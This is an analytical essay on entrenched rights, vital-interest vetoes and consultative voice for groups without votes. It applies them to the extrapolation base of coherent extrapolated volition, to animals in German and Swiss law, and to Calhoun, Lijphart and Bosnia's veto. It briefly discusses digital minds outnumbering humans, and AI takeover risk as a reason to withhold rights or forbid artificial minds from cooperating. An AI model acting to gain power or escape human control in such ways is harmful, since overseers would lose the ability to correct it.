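# Entrenched rights, vital-interest vetoes and consultative voice for groups without full votes

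## Being cared about, being protected, being heard and having a vote

Entrenched rights, vital-interest vetoes and consultative voice give a group some standing in collective decisions without a full share of the votes. An entrenched right limits what the deciders may do, and changing it takes more than an ordinary decision. Many constitutions, for example, prevent a simple majority from changing basic liberties. A vital-interest veto lets a group block a decision only if it affects interests that the rules define in advance as core to the group. A consultative voice guarantees a group a hearing but gives it no power to decide or block. All three arrangements fall between having an equal vote and depending on the goodwill of those who have one.

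Lawyers and political scientists have studied entrenched rights, vital-interest vetoes and consultative voice mostly for human minorities, but the problem of protecting groups without full votes also arises in writing about AI. One long-standing proposal is that a very powerful AI should carry out the considered wishes of humanity. In its standard form, the proposal counts only the wishes of people alive at the start. Animals, and any artificial minds that come to have interests of their own, would depend on human goodwill at least until humans chose to include them. Whether anything could secure their place after that is a constitutional question, with the AI's starting procedure serving as the constitution.

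### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that a very capable AI should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and had thought longer. The idea is known as CEV. Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Besides correcting for missing facts, which is the simplest case, the AI would work out what Fred would want if he could think faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of everyone else.

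For a whole population, the AI would model each person's mind, apply these corrections to the model and not to the person's brain, and look for places where the corrected wishes agree. It would act on the agreement and leave the rest open. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page that restates the idea, gives the example that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, while opinions on pizza toppings would still vary. The AI should therefore stop people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their choice of toppings.

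In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement grows with the number of people who share a wish, how strongly they feel and how settled their thinking is. He gives no formula, but he suggests that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.

The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and counts. Yudkowsky limits it to the humans alive when the AI starts. Arbital includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients who turn out to be retrievable. It leaves out the dead, other mammals and any thinking life elsewhere in the universe, largely on the ground that the living can agree on "everyone now alive" as the boundary without fighting over it.

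Yudkowsky calls the whole procedure for extrapolating and combining people's wishes a dynamic, and he presents CEV as only the initial one. The programmers need to write something good enough to work out what people would want in its place. That might be a better extrapolator, a legislature, a constitution or no AI of this kind at all. The initial dynamic can replace itself so that humanity has a way to correct the programmers' mistakes, which would be permanent if they wrote their own moral principles into the machine.

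Nobody knows how to build such a system, and Arbital advises against trying it with a first advanced AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor of its own programme and does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate. But the question of who counts remains even without CEV. Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* takes up an argument that the designers of any system that learns values must themselves decide whose values or interests to include, how to identify them and how to combine them. The designers cannot leave the first decision to the AI, because it would have to know whose views to consult before it could consult them.

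### How newcomers could be admitted, and removed

Because the initial dynamic can replace itself, it can also change its own extrapolation base. The AI would first extrapolate the wishes of living humans, which could include wishes about whom the next version should count. If the extrapolated humans agreed to admit chimpanzees, the next version would extrapolate chimpanzees as well and give their wishes weight. Yudkowsky proposes to "let the majority volition choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees" at the next round of rewriting.

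It is unclear how large a majority that takes. The 2004 essay refers to a majority, while Arbital refers to a supermajority for the similar case of admitting the dead. In a late revision of the essay, Yudkowsky wanted a sufficiently strong win to allow the winning side to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, without compromising with the losing side, but he didn't define "sufficiently strong". So CEV has an amendment rule (a rule for changing the other rules), but its most important number, the size of the majority required, is unspecified.

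Until such a decision, everyone outside the base is an object of concern, meaning that their welfare counts only as far as the deciders care about it. Animals have no voting strength, so according to Arbital, a person who wants them protected when most others are indifferent or opposed has to use part of their own. Moret compares the animals' position to that of women under a CEV that extrapolated only men, where women's interests would matter only as much as men, after ideal reflection, thought they should. Moret would have the wishes of every sentient being count from the moment it exists, with no admission vote.

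Even if humans vote newcomers in, a later round of rewriting can take away whatever an earlier round granted. The members of the original base may still hold most of the voting weight after the admission, and the procedure that admitted the newcomers can also remove them. Yudkowsky concedes that a selfish majority might rewrite the dynamic to include only itself.

Even unselfish incumbents might admit a group while it is small and accommodating its interests takes little sacrifice, then reconsider once the two groups want the same resources. A defender of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) can answer that extrapolated humans have already thought the matter through, so any later reversal would reflect something they had learned. That answer is fair if the admission rests on a settled moral view, but weaker if the admission rests on circumstances, since Yudkowsky himself expects humanity's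 extrapolated volition to change as people grow and make further decisions. Newcomers who lost their standing this way would also have no say in whether the change counted as learning.

### Four positions

A newcomer may be cared about, protected, heard or given an equal vote. These positions differ in what the newcomer can do when the incumbents would prefer to do something else. Protection takes two forms, the entrenched right and the vital-interest veto.

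A group that is only an object of concern has no power to influence decisions itself. Its welfare counts only if the incumbents sympathize with it, and if they stop, there is no rule to appeal to. Strictly speaking, most animal-welfare statutes leave animals in this position, because a legislature can repeal them by the same ordinary vote that passed them.

An entrenched right rules out certain outcomes for its holder, whatever the incumbents currently want. The holder doesn't have to act for the right to work, so it suits beings who cannot speak or organise, provided that something else, such as a court or the AI's own procedure, enforces it. Standard CEV contains no such rights. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls it "volitional all the way down" and proposes instead a set of constraints, including honesty, that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not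 override. Those constraints govern how the AI behaves and give newcomers no standing, but an entrenched right would need the same protection from being overridden.

A vital-interest veto protects the same interests as entrenched rights, but by a different method. The holder, or somebody acting for it, has to notice the threat and object, and somebody has to rule on whether the interest at stake is vital. The veto applies only to vital interests, whereas a general veto can block decisions on any subject and so tempts its holder to withhold consent until it gets benefits unrelated to the interest the veto was meant to protect. Rights and vetoes can only stop things, so neither lets a newcomer bring about a policy it would like.

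A being with consultative voice can present facts and arguments to decision-makers and oblige them to listen. It affects the outcome only by changing their minds about how much newcomers matter or what a policy would do to newcomers.

An equal vote gives a newcomer's own wishes the same voting weight as an incumbent's. It lets the newcomer join majorities and trade support, which none of the other positions allows. The vote alone does not let them stop a majority they have not joined.

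Being cared about, being protected, being heard and having a vote can't simply be ranked with the vote at the top, as a simple numerical example can show. Surveys of opinion on AI distinguish some of the four. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked respondents to suppose that an AI system had subjective experience, and then to rate separately whether it should receive the care people give to pets, legal protection from harm, and some civil and political rights. The last item covers both freedom of expression and voting, so respondents could not say that an AI should be heard but not have a vote.

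### Ninety incumbents and ten newcomers

A hypothetical community of 90 incumbents and 10 newcomers has to choose among three policies, P, Q and R, and the status quo, S. The payoffs are in units of welfare, and for now a unit represents the same amount of welfare for everybody.

| Policy | Each incumbent | Each newcomer | Incumbents' total | Newcomers' total | Overall sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
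| P | +2 | −50 | +180 | −500 | −320 |
| Q | +1 | +1 | +90 | +10 | +100 |
| R | +0.2 | +5 | +18 | +50 | +68 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P is mildly good for incumbents and ruinous for newcomers. Q is good for everyone. Newcomers like R best, but it gives incumbents very little.

Start with pure concern. Only the incumbents decide, and each of them judges a policy by the incumbents' total plus c times the newcomers' total. The number c is the concern weight: at c = 0 a newcomer's welfare is worth nothing to the incumbents, and at c = 1 it is worth as much as their own. The scores are then

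- P: 180 − 500c
- Q: 90 + 10c
- R: 18 + 50c
- S: 0

P beats Q when 180 − 500c > 90 + 10c, or c < 90/510, about 0.18. Moving from Q to P gives each of the 90 incumbents one more unit and takes 51 units from each of the 10 newcomers, so the incumbents gain 90 in total and the newcomers lose 510. Below the threshold P also beats R and S, so the incumbents choose it. Above the threshold they choose Q. R overtakes Q only when c exceeds 1.8, which means the incumbents care about newcomers nearly twice as much as about themselves.

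Concern therefore protects the newcomers quite well in this example, as long as there is enough of it. Incumbents who count a newcomer's loss at a fifth of their own (c = 0.20) choose Q. But the protection ends abruptly, after a drop in concern so small that the incumbents might not remark on it. If c falls to 0.15, the score of P rises from 80 to 105 while that of Q slips from 92 to 91.5. The incumbents then choose P, and each newcomer goes from +1 to −50.

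If every newcomer has an equal vote and each person votes for the option that benefits them most, P defeats each of Q, R and S by 90 to 10. The newcomers end up at −50 each despite having full political equality. They would have had +1 each with no vote under incumbents whose concern weight was 0.2.

Voters may have consciences. If the incumbents vote on their concern-weighted judgment and all share the same c, then c determines the result and the ten extra votes change nothing. The votes matter when the incumbents are divided. To beat P, Q needs the support of 46 of the 90 incumbents if newcomers cannot vote, and 41 if they can. Needing five fewer sympathetic incumbents is a gain, but a small one for a group with this much at stake.

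A rule that adds up utilities and gives newcomers full weight chooses Q, which totals +100, over P, which totals −320. Impartial incumbents with c = 1 would reach the same totals, but under pure concern the incumbents' feelings set the newcomers' weight and can lower it, whereas here the rule sets it. Once newcomers were in the base, CEV might behave more like this sum than like a ballot, because Yudkowsky's coherence takes account of how strongly people want things.

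The sum depends on the assumption about units, however. Shulman and Bostrom (2021) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the standard construction of a utility function defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences, so comparing preferences between agents requires a further rule. One simple rule scores each agent's best option 1 and worst option 0. On that scale P scores 90, Q about 54, R 19 and S about 9, and the newcomers lose again. Full weight in a sum of utilities helps them only if the procedure counts a loss of 51 units as larger than a gain of one.

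The result also depends on the number of newcomers. With one newcomer instead of ten, and the original units, P totals 180 − 50 = 130 and Q totals 91, so P comes out ahead and the newcomer is sacrificed even when their interests get full weight. An entrenched right against treatment like P would protect one newcomer just as it would protect ten.

At the other extreme, 91 selfish newcomers with equal votes would outvote the 90 incumbents and choose R. The incumbents would still get +0.2 each, but only because the payoffs happen to fall that way. Majority rule does no more for an outvoted incumbent than for an outvoted newcomer. This case worries people who write about digital minds, which could multiply far faster than humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* notes that if such minds were a vast majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including over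 property. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of such minds. They also hold that two beings can have the same moral status without being entitled to the same treatment in every respect, including political power.

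If that is right, incumbents have a reason to withhold equal votes that need not rest on contempt for the newcomers, and the intermediate positions are worth considering in their own right. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that some future AI systems could be persons in the full political sense, but finds it untenable simply to extend human rights and responsibilities to them, because they would differ from humans in so many ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests there is a case for giving digital people negative rights, which require others to leave them alone, including the rights to hold property and make contracts. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. So even protections short of a vote may disadvantage incumbents, and how much depends on what the protections forbid.

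## Entrenched rights for those who cannot vote

In the community of 90 incumbents and 10 newcomers, an entrenched right could take the form of a floor: no policy may leave a newcomer below zero, the level of the status quo. If A is the set of available policies and uᵢ(x) is what policy x gives newcomer i, the incumbents may choose only from the smaller set

A* = {x in A : uᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every newcomer i}

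P gives each newcomer −50, so it drops out. The incumbents score the remaining options, Q, R and S, as before, with concern weight c.

Without the floor, the incumbents switched to P once c fell below about 0.18. With the floor, they choose Q even when c is zero, because Q is the best remaining policy for themselves. A negative c means that they count a newcomer's gain as a bad thing, but Q, at 90 + 10c, still stays ahead of the status quo until c falls to −9. The floor therefore leaves each incumbent one unit worse off than under P, and as long as c is above −9, the newcomers' safety no longer depends on how the incumbents feel about them.

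The floor guarantees newcomers nothing above zero, though. A fifth policy that gave each incumbent +1.5 and each newcomer exactly 0 would pass the test. It would score 135 whatever c is, so the incumbents would choose it unless c exceeded 2.34, in which case they would choose R. Under the fifth policy, the newcomers would lose the +1 they would have had under Q. A floor of +1 would rule it out and leave Q and R. But a floor of +2 would leave only R, so whoever wrote the rule would in effect have chosen the policy, and a floor of +6 would rule out every policy, including the status quo. A strict floor also applies however large the benefit it blocks. It would forbid a policy worth +100 to every incumbent if one newcomer lost a tenth of a unit. Few people would defend that result, so real rights tend to have exceptions, which people then argue about.

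The choice of zero point also matters. In the example, the status quo is tolerable for the newcomers. If they already live in cages, a floor at the status quo only guarantees that their situation gets no worse.

### Rights compared with votes

Levinson (2012), in *Rights and Votes*, treats rights and votes as two tools for the same job, which is protecting vulnerable groups from dominant ones. Rights work on the outcomes, votes on the process that produces them. (Levinson, a constitutional lawyer, uses "votes" broadly, so that the word covers vetoes and reserved seats as well as ballots.)

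A group with votes can use them on a wide range of issues and redirect them when its interests change, but it may lose every time. Rights offer a guarantee, though seldom a complete one, on a short list of issues fixed in advance. Judges balance rights against other interests, and legislatures can override some of them. Even so, a right can settle in its holder's favour an issue that would otherwise be open to dispute.

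Whether votes or rights are worth more to a group depends on what it wants. Black voters in the United States used their votes to get better municipal services, more government jobs and higher welfare benefits, and no conventional list of rights would have covered all of that. Levinson expects rights to work better for groups with a few intense, lasting interests that they don't want to trade for anything else. Many animals plausibly fit that description, since rights not to be killed, hurt or closely confined would cover much of what matters to them. It's much harder to say whether artificial minds fit it, because their interests might change with every new version.

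Votes are of little use to very small groups, which will lose under majority rule however fair the count is. A unanimity rule, which many juries use, lets even one dissenter block a decision, but it also brings deadlock and high costs. A right's protection does not depend on the size of the group, as the case of the single newcomer showed.

Other groups cannot get votes at all. Levinson's example is the foreigners whom the United States held at Guantanamo Bay as enemy combatants. They had no vote in American elections, though American decisions affected them about as severely as decisions can. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) the Supreme Court held that they had a constitutional right to habeas corpus, which lets a prisoner ask a court to review the detention. Giving a vote to everyone whom a decision affects would, if done consistently, let almost everyone in the world vote on almost everything,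 and hardly anyone wants that for American elections. Rights may therefore be the only practical protection for such groups. Newcomers outside an extrapolation base are in much the same position, at least until the incumbents admit them.

### The problem of the incomplete list

James Madison opposed a bill of rights at Virginia's ratifying convention in 1788, arguing that "an enumeration which is not complete is not safe." If a constitution lists some rights, officials may infer that they are free to do anything the list leaves out. Alexander Hamilton argued that nobody can define even a listed right tightly enough to prevent evasion. Two centuries later, the constitutional theorist John Hart Ely argued more broadly that majorities can oppress minorities in more ways than any finite list could cover. He therefore wanted constitutional law to concentrate on keeping the political process open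 to everybody.

Madison worried that a right left off a constitutional list would be treated as denied, and the Ninth Amendment rules out that reading. Lists of rights can also grow. American courts have extended constitutional protection to women and to gay and lesbian people, and South Africa's constitution guarantees access to housing, food, water and health care, along with language and cultural rights. Levinson accepts that these measures narrow the gap between rights and votes but doubts that they close it. Communities have permanent decision-making bodies because they can't foresee all the decisions they will face, and for the same reason they can't foresee all the rights they will need.

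But Madison and Ely were comparing a list of rights with a share of political power. For a being that can't have such a share, the alternative to an incomplete list is usually no protection at all, so the objection that lists are incomplete is a reason to draft them carefully, not to reject them.

The advice is hard to follow. The floor in the running example covers every kind of harm only because the example specifies everyone's payoffs. A real constitution needs either a list of forbidden acts or a general standard such as "no serious harm". If the list forbids only killing and injuring newcomers, and P is to drain the lake they live on, then P is lawful. A general standard would forbid P, but somebody has to decide what counts as serious harm, and that person will probably be an incumbent.

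Ely trusted judges with such questions because they don't have to win elections. In *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, Doerfler and Moyn (2022) reply that this trust rests on a guess that officials are less bigoted than ordinary citizens, and they find little in American history to support it. The Supreme Court repeatedly struck down laws Congress had passed to protect minorities. Courts in the United States and elsewhere have also been less willing than legislatures to enforce positive duties, such as a duty to provide something. Doerfler and Moyn would therefore leave it to democratic politics to protect minorities. That is reasonable for minorities that can vote and campaign, but a group without votes can rely only on legislators' sympathy. Even if judges protect such a group poorly, it doesn't follow that legislators would protect it better.

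### Who enforces the right

A detainee at Guantanamo could at least instruct a lawyer, but a baby or a hen can't. Courts appoint guardians to sue on behalf of children and adults who can't manage their own affairs, but these wards can't dismiss a guardian who is lazy or has other loyalties.

Public prosecutors can also act without a complaint from the victim. In 2019 a court in Ulm, Germany, sentenced a pig breeder to three years in prison after more than 1,600 pigs died in appalling conditions in his sheds. But prosecution works against people who break the law, so it does little when the government has authorised the harm.

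The remaining possibility is to let associations sue. In *The impact of including animals in the constitution*, Verniers reviews more than 500 German court decisions from before November 2019 and finds that litigation is lopsided because no federal rule lets associations sue. If the authorities refuse a licence for an animal experiment, the researcher can appeal, but if they grant it, nobody can appeal for the animals. As a result, courts hear complaints about too much protection but almost none about too little.

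Eight of Germany's sixteen states have given animal welfare groups standing, the legal capacity to bring a case, whereas nature conservation groups have it throughout the country. North Rhine-Westphalia gave animal welfare groups standing in 2013 and let the law expire at the end of 2018. The state government pointed out that the groups had brought only seven cases, although opponents of the law had predicted a flood of them. One case challenged goose pulling, a traditional contest that uses killed geese. The court agreed to hear the complaint but rejected it because people ate the geese afterwards.

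From 1992 the Swiss canton of Zurich had an official lawyer who represented animals in cruelty prosecutions, a role closer to that of a public guardian. In March 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers in every canton, and Zurich abolished its own post later that year.

### Animals in the German and Swiss constitutions

By 2022, eleven national constitutions included some duty towards animals. Germany's is the best studied. In 2002 its parliament added the words "and the animals" to Article 20a of the Basic Law, which already required the state to protect the natural foundations of life. The immediate cause was a Constitutional Court decision in favour of a Muslim butcher whom the authorities had refused a permit to slaughter animals without stunning them.

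Article 20a is a state objective, which obliges the legislature, the executive and the courts to protect animals but gives no individual, human or animal, a right to sue. The duty is entrenched, since removing it would take a vote of two-thirds of both houses of parliament.

Germany's 2002 constitutional provision on animal protection works mainly by changing what judges may weigh. The Basic Law guarantees freedom of art, teaching, research and religion without saying when the state may limit them, and under German doctrine only another constitutional interest can justify a limit. Before 2002 the Animal Welfare Act had only the force of an ordinary statute, so it lost in a direct conflict with these freedoms. In 1990 a court in Kassel ruled for a performance artist who had put a live canary into an egg mixture, although it accepted that the bird was suffering. Verniers finds that courts now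 consistently favour animals over artistic freedom. Rulings on teaching have changed in the same direction. In the 1990s judges let a professor at Giessen use live rats in class although a film would have shown the same thing, but in 2018 a court in Cologne refused to allow routine teaching experiments on mice because students could watch a video.

German courts have disagreed about how far licensing authorities can restrict animal research. In 2003, the Giessen administrative court ruled that an authority that had refused to permit experiments on rats could examine the researcher's ethical justification for itself. According to DRZE's *Proceedings before Giessen Administrative Court*, the judges derived this power partly from the new constitutional status of animal protection, and they agreed that the experiments were neither indispensable nor ethically acceptable. But in 2014 the Federal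 Administrative Court upheld a ruling against the licensing authority in Bremen, which had tried to stop experiments in which macaques sat fixed in a chair and got water only when they responded to images. The lower court had held that the authority had no discretion to refuse a licence if the application met the conditions in the statute.

The courts changed their position least on religious slaughter, the issue that produced the amendment. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2006 that the exemption in the Animal Welfare Act still stood and that any change was up to the legislature.

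Farming has hardly changed either. In 2013 North Rhine-Westphalia ordered hatcheries to stop killing male chicks, which cannot lay eggs and are too lean to fatten for meat, but the courts annulled the order. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the economic value of high-laying breeds did not in itself justify the killing, but it too left any ban to parliament, which passed one in 2021. Verniers also notes that the number of animals in the German livestock industry has not fallen since 2002.

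The amendment's clearest success in farming concerns laying hens. In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down a regulation on cages because the ministry had not properly consulted its animal protection committee. The government of Rhineland-Palatinate brought the case, so one public body enforced the duty against another. Verniers reads the decision as an instance of the standstill effect, under which the state may not reduce the protection animals already have. This is the floor at zero from the running example. It can stop a government from making hens' housing worse, but it doesn't require the government to improve on the poor housing that existed when the amendment passed. Even in this case, a European directive against battery cages may have mattered more than Article 20a.

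Broadly, the clause has made a difference where the competing human interest was small, as with a lecturer who could show a film instead. Judges deferred to parliament when the other side was a religious community or a whole industry. Some of the apparent gains may owe more to changing attitudes than to the constitution, since comparing earlier and later cases can't separate the two. Verniers thinks the Animal Welfare Act alone would probably have led to the same results in disputes about people's livelihoods. Officials were often more protective than judges. They refused permits for slaughter and experiments, and courts overruled them. This fits poorly with Ely's view of courts, though these courts seldom heard from anybody on the animals' side.

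Switzerland's constitution has referred to the dignity of living beings since 1992, at first in a provision about genetic technology. The Animal Welfare Act later applied the idea to the treatment of animals generally. In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court relied on this principle when it upheld the refusal of two experiments on macaques in Zurich. The case reached the courts because Zurich law allows the canton's commission on animal experiments to appeal against a permit. German law has no such provision. Swiss voters have been less willing to give animals rights of their own. In February 2022 about three-quarters of voters in the canton of Basel-Stadt rejected a right to life and to bodily and mental integrity for non-human primates.

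### Rights or representatives

The Dutch legal scholar Janneke Vink thinks animals should have the rights that Basel refused. In *The open society and its animals*, Vink (2019) starts from the principle that a democracy should consider everyone whose interests its decisions affect. She derives five criteria from this principle: the state's institutions must include a place for animals' interests, humans must act on the animals' behalf, the law must require them to do so, they must consider the animals' interests independently of human ones, and the duty must extend to all sentient animals living in the territory.

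Vink objects to political representation for animals because she thinks the law must bind the humans involved. Human voters can choose and remove their representatives, but animals cannot, so a representative who neglects them faces no penalty. She considers several designs, including an animal ombudsman and reserved seats in parliament, and finds that taking animals' interests seriously remains optional under each. Constitutional rights would bind every branch of government whether or not anyone in office cared. She has in mind individual rights against interference, similar in type to those that humans already hold. She thinks a state objective like Germany's offers few guarantees but could be a useful step towards such rights.

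Vink's argument against representatives also applies, to some extent, to the people who would enforce the rights. An animal can't sack a bad lawyer or a bad member of parliament, and it has no influence over who becomes a judge. The best reply is probably that a judge must apply the constitution and give reasons, while a legislator can vote either way without explanation. That difference is real but seems to be one of degree, since the judges in the German cases gave reasons and still left decisions about slaughter and chicks to parliament.

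Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon (2021) debate the alternative in *Realizing Interspecies Democracy*. Sue Donaldson, who developed her position with the philosopher Will Kymlicka, agrees with Vink that animals need basic legal protection but wants them to take part in politics as well. She mainly objects to dividing political agents, who can act for themselves, from political patients, whom others must look after. Men once used this division to justify ruling women, and empires used it to justify ruling their colonies. She would instead ask how institutions could let every member of society influence the decisions that shape its life, including where and with whom it lives. In support, she cites the UN convention on disability, which attributes barriers to participation to people's surroundings rather than their individual capacities.

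Vink replies that a dog choosing one walk over another is expressing a preference, which is not yet a political act. In her view, politics means shaping common rules, which requires understanding those rules and other people's interests. If every private choice counted as political, she adds, there would be no private life left. Donaldson answers that keeping one's seat on a bus is usually not political, but it was when Rosa Parks did it in Montgomery in 1955, because of who controlled the seats. The analogy is imperfect, since Parks understood the system she was defying and a dog pulling on a lead presumably doesn't. But it does show that the act alone can't settle whether something is political.

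The British political theorist Alasdair Cochrane takes a position between the two. In *Sentientist Politics* (2018), he argues that animals should have basic rights and legislators whose sole job is to represent them. His proposal does not assume that animals are political agents, but it faces Vink's problem of accountability.

In the running example, Vink's rights would remove P, but no right could bring about R or make the incumbents prefer Q to the policy that gives newcomers nothing. Someone would have to argue for those things from inside the process, and on this point Donaldson and Cochrane have the stronger case. But Vink is right that representation alone is a poor defence against P, since the newcomers would have too few representatives to win that vote. The two approaches are less opposed than they sound in the debate. If only one is available, the choice depends on whether the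 newcomers have more to fear from catastrophe or from neglect. Here they should choose the rights, because the payoffs are −50 on one side and +5 on the other.

### Whether constitutional rights change what governments do

Countries added many rights to their constitutions between 1946 and 2016. The number rose from 4 to 24 for a country at the tenth percentile, and from 38 to 62 for one at the ninetieth. These figures come from the law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, who have tested whether the additions make any difference. Their paper *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights* summarises the statistical part of their 2020 book, which uses data on 194 countries over the same period.

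For each of eight rights, they compare the text of the constitution with an index of what governments actually do. Three of the rights are organisational, meaning people exercise them largely through organisations: freedom of religion and the rights to unionise and to form political parties. The other five are free speech, freedom of movement, education, health care and the prohibition of torture.

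Their comparisons become more demanding. They first compare countries that have the right with countries that don't, which proves little because the two groups differ in many other ways. Next they follow each country for five years before and five years after it adopts the right. Then they add a control group of countries that left the same right unchanged over the same eleven years. Last, they run a regression on this sample, controlling for other factors that could influence both the adoption of the right and respect for it.

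Countries with a right to unionise protect workers slightly better than countries without one. Protection improves from the year of adoption, while it gradually declines in the control countries, and the association is also positive and statistically significant in the regression. Organisational rights in general show similar improvements, but Chilton and Versteeg find little change in how well governments respect individual rights after adopting them. *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (Chilton and Versteeg 2016), an earlier article on six political rights, proposed that organisational rights are better protected because they create bodies with both the motive and the means to defend them. A union needs the right in order to exist and has members, money and lawyers to fight for it, whereas the victim of an illegal beating usually has none of these resources.

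Well-organised groups can gain something from constitutional rights even where judges are not independent. A companion piece, *our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, points out that even authoritarian governments often want to appear to follow the constitution, so an organisation that publicises violations can be hard to ignore.

Chilton and Versteeg don't claim to have proved causation. A government that adds a right to unionise may already have decided to treat unions better. Five years may also be too short for a right to free speech to take effect, although over a longer period it becomes harder to attribute any improvement to the constitution. And a finding of no average change doesn't mean that individual rights never help anyone, as *Boumediene* helped the detainees. Still, vague drafting or weak courts can't easily explain the contrast between the two kinds of right, since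 both kinds appear in the same constitutions and depend on the same judges.

This is a problem for rights holders who can't organise. Animals most need protection from killing, pain and confinement, which is far more like the prohibition of torture than the right to unionise. Animal charities organise on their behalf, but unlike a union's members, a charity's supporters lose nothing themselves when a right fails and can move on to another cause. Charities also need the right to sue. In Germany, conservation groups have it everywhere but animal groups have it only in some states, though the same article of the constitution covers both causes. Artificial minds might be in a better position than animals if they could communicate and cooperate with one another, but incumbents who feared a takeover would have reason to forbid this.

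The alternative is a check that requires no complaint. France's Constitutional Council must review every organic law, a class of statute that fills in the details of the constitution, before it takes effect. The floor in the running example works the same way, screening out P before the incumbents compare the policies. Nobody has to notice the danger to the newcomers or bring a case on their behalf, but somebody must correctly estimate what P would do to them.

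## Vetoes limited to vital interests in actual constitutions

With a vital-interest veto, the people a policy threatens make the first estimate of the harm. Suppose the 10 newcomers in the running example may block any policy that would harm one of them by more than 10 units. They can then block P, which harms each of them by 50, but not Q or R. The 90 incumbents choose Q even if they care nothing about newcomers, so the outcome is the same as with an entrenched floor at zero.

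A group can waive a veto, unlike a floor. It might accept a loss now in return for a promise of help later, which a floor that tests one policy at a time would forbid. It would be very unlikely to waive its veto over P, because its losses would far exceed any compensation the incumbents could give it out of their gains.

With a general veto, by contrast, the newcomers could also refuse Q and announce that they will accept only R, which gives them +5 each instead of +1. If neither side gives way, the status quo continues and everyone gets 0. A selfish newcomer does better on average by holding out if the chance that the incumbents will yield is above one in five, since 5 × 1/5 = 1. Each incumbent gets 0.2 from R and 1 from Q, so they do better on average by refusing R if they see more than a one-in-five chance that the newcomers will back down. Both sides can therefore reasonably hold out,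 which leaves the status quo in place.

This is holdout, because Q does the newcomers no harm and they block it only because they gain from blocking. Even when the tactic succeeds, total welfare drops from 100 to 68. Somebody who thinks the newcomers deserve more than Q gives them may accept that loss, but that is an argument for redistribution rather than protection. Limiting the veto to severe harm removes the opportunity for holdout, provided that someone can enforce the limit.

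### From Calhoun to Lijphart

The best-known early theory of group vetoes comes from John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician who was US vice-president from 1825 to 1832. In *A Disquisition on Government*, published in 1851 after his death, he contrasts the numerical majority, a majority of individuals, with the concurrent majority, which requires the consent of each major interest in the community. Each interest would have either a share in making the laws or a veto over them.

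Calhoun expected critics to say that this would produce deadlock. He replied that twelve jurors usually agree because they know they must, and that fear of anarchy would push rival interests towards compromise in the same way. His reply is partly right, but the pressure is greatest on whichever side minds deadlock more, so a group that is content with things as they are can wait.

Calhoun wanted to protect Southern slaveholders, who were content with things as they were. In 1828 he secretly drafted South Carolina's protest against a federal tariff, which argued that a state could nullify a federal law within its own borders. Two years later he wrote privately that the tariff was only the occasion of the quarrel, and that the real cause was the South's "peculiar" domestic institution, meaning slavery. He told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was a positive good. The white South was a shrinking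 minority nationally, and a veto would have protected its slaveholders from interference. Enslaved people, who made up more than half of South Carolina's population in 1850, had more at stake than anyone else but no place in the concurrent majority.

The problem lies partly in how Calhoun drew the groups, but also in the veto itself. A veto protects whatever happens when nothing passes, and the groups that obtain one tend to be organised already. A minority in the national legislature may be the dominant group in its own region, and its veto then protects its power over people who have none.

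The Dutch-born political scientist Arend Lijphart revived the idea for a different purpose, to explain why some deeply divided countries, such as the Netherlands and Belgium, had remained stable democracies. *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) describes consociational democracy, in which all the main groups govern together, share public posts in proportion to their size, run many of their own affairs and can veto decisions that threaten their vital interests. Lijphart acknowledges his debt to Calhoun. He thought groups would seldom abuse the veto, because each has one and overuse invites retaliation, and because a group that knows it can block a threat feels safe enough not to look for threats everywhere.

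Lijphart later demoted the veto to a secondary feature of the system, as the Bosnian legal scholar Nedim Kulenović notes in *Uloga sudova/vijeća u određenju sadržaja pojma vitalnog interesa naroda*, a paper on how courts define vital interests.

A vital-interest veto needs rules on who may invoke it, which subjects it covers, who judges whether the interest is vital, and what happens next, and constitutions differ on all four.

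| | Who invokes it | On what | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, state parliament | Most of one people's five delegates | A "vital interest", which the constitution leaves undefined | Constitutional Court | The bill needs a majority within each of three peoples |
| Republika Srpska, one of Bosnia's two entities | One people's caucus | A list of subjects with a catch-all clause | A council of the entity's constitutional court | The bill falls |
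| Northern Ireland since 2022 | 30 of 90 members, from at least two parties | Most Assembly votes | Nobody | After 14 days, the measure needs cross-community support |
| Belgium | Three-quarters of one language group in a chamber | Bills that could gravely damage relations between the communities | The cabinet gives an opinion and the chamber decides | A delay of up to 30 days |

### Bosnia and Herzegovina's procedure

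Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which ended a war among Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, the country's three main peoples. The constitution calls them constituent peoples and gives each five of the fifteen seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of the state parliament. The Parliamentary Assembly of BiH's *Protection of the vital national Interest* sets out the first stages of the veto.

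1. At least three of a people's five delegates declare a proposed decision destructive of their people's vital interest.
2. If no other people's delegates object to this declaration, the proposal needs a majority of those present and voting within each of the three groups.
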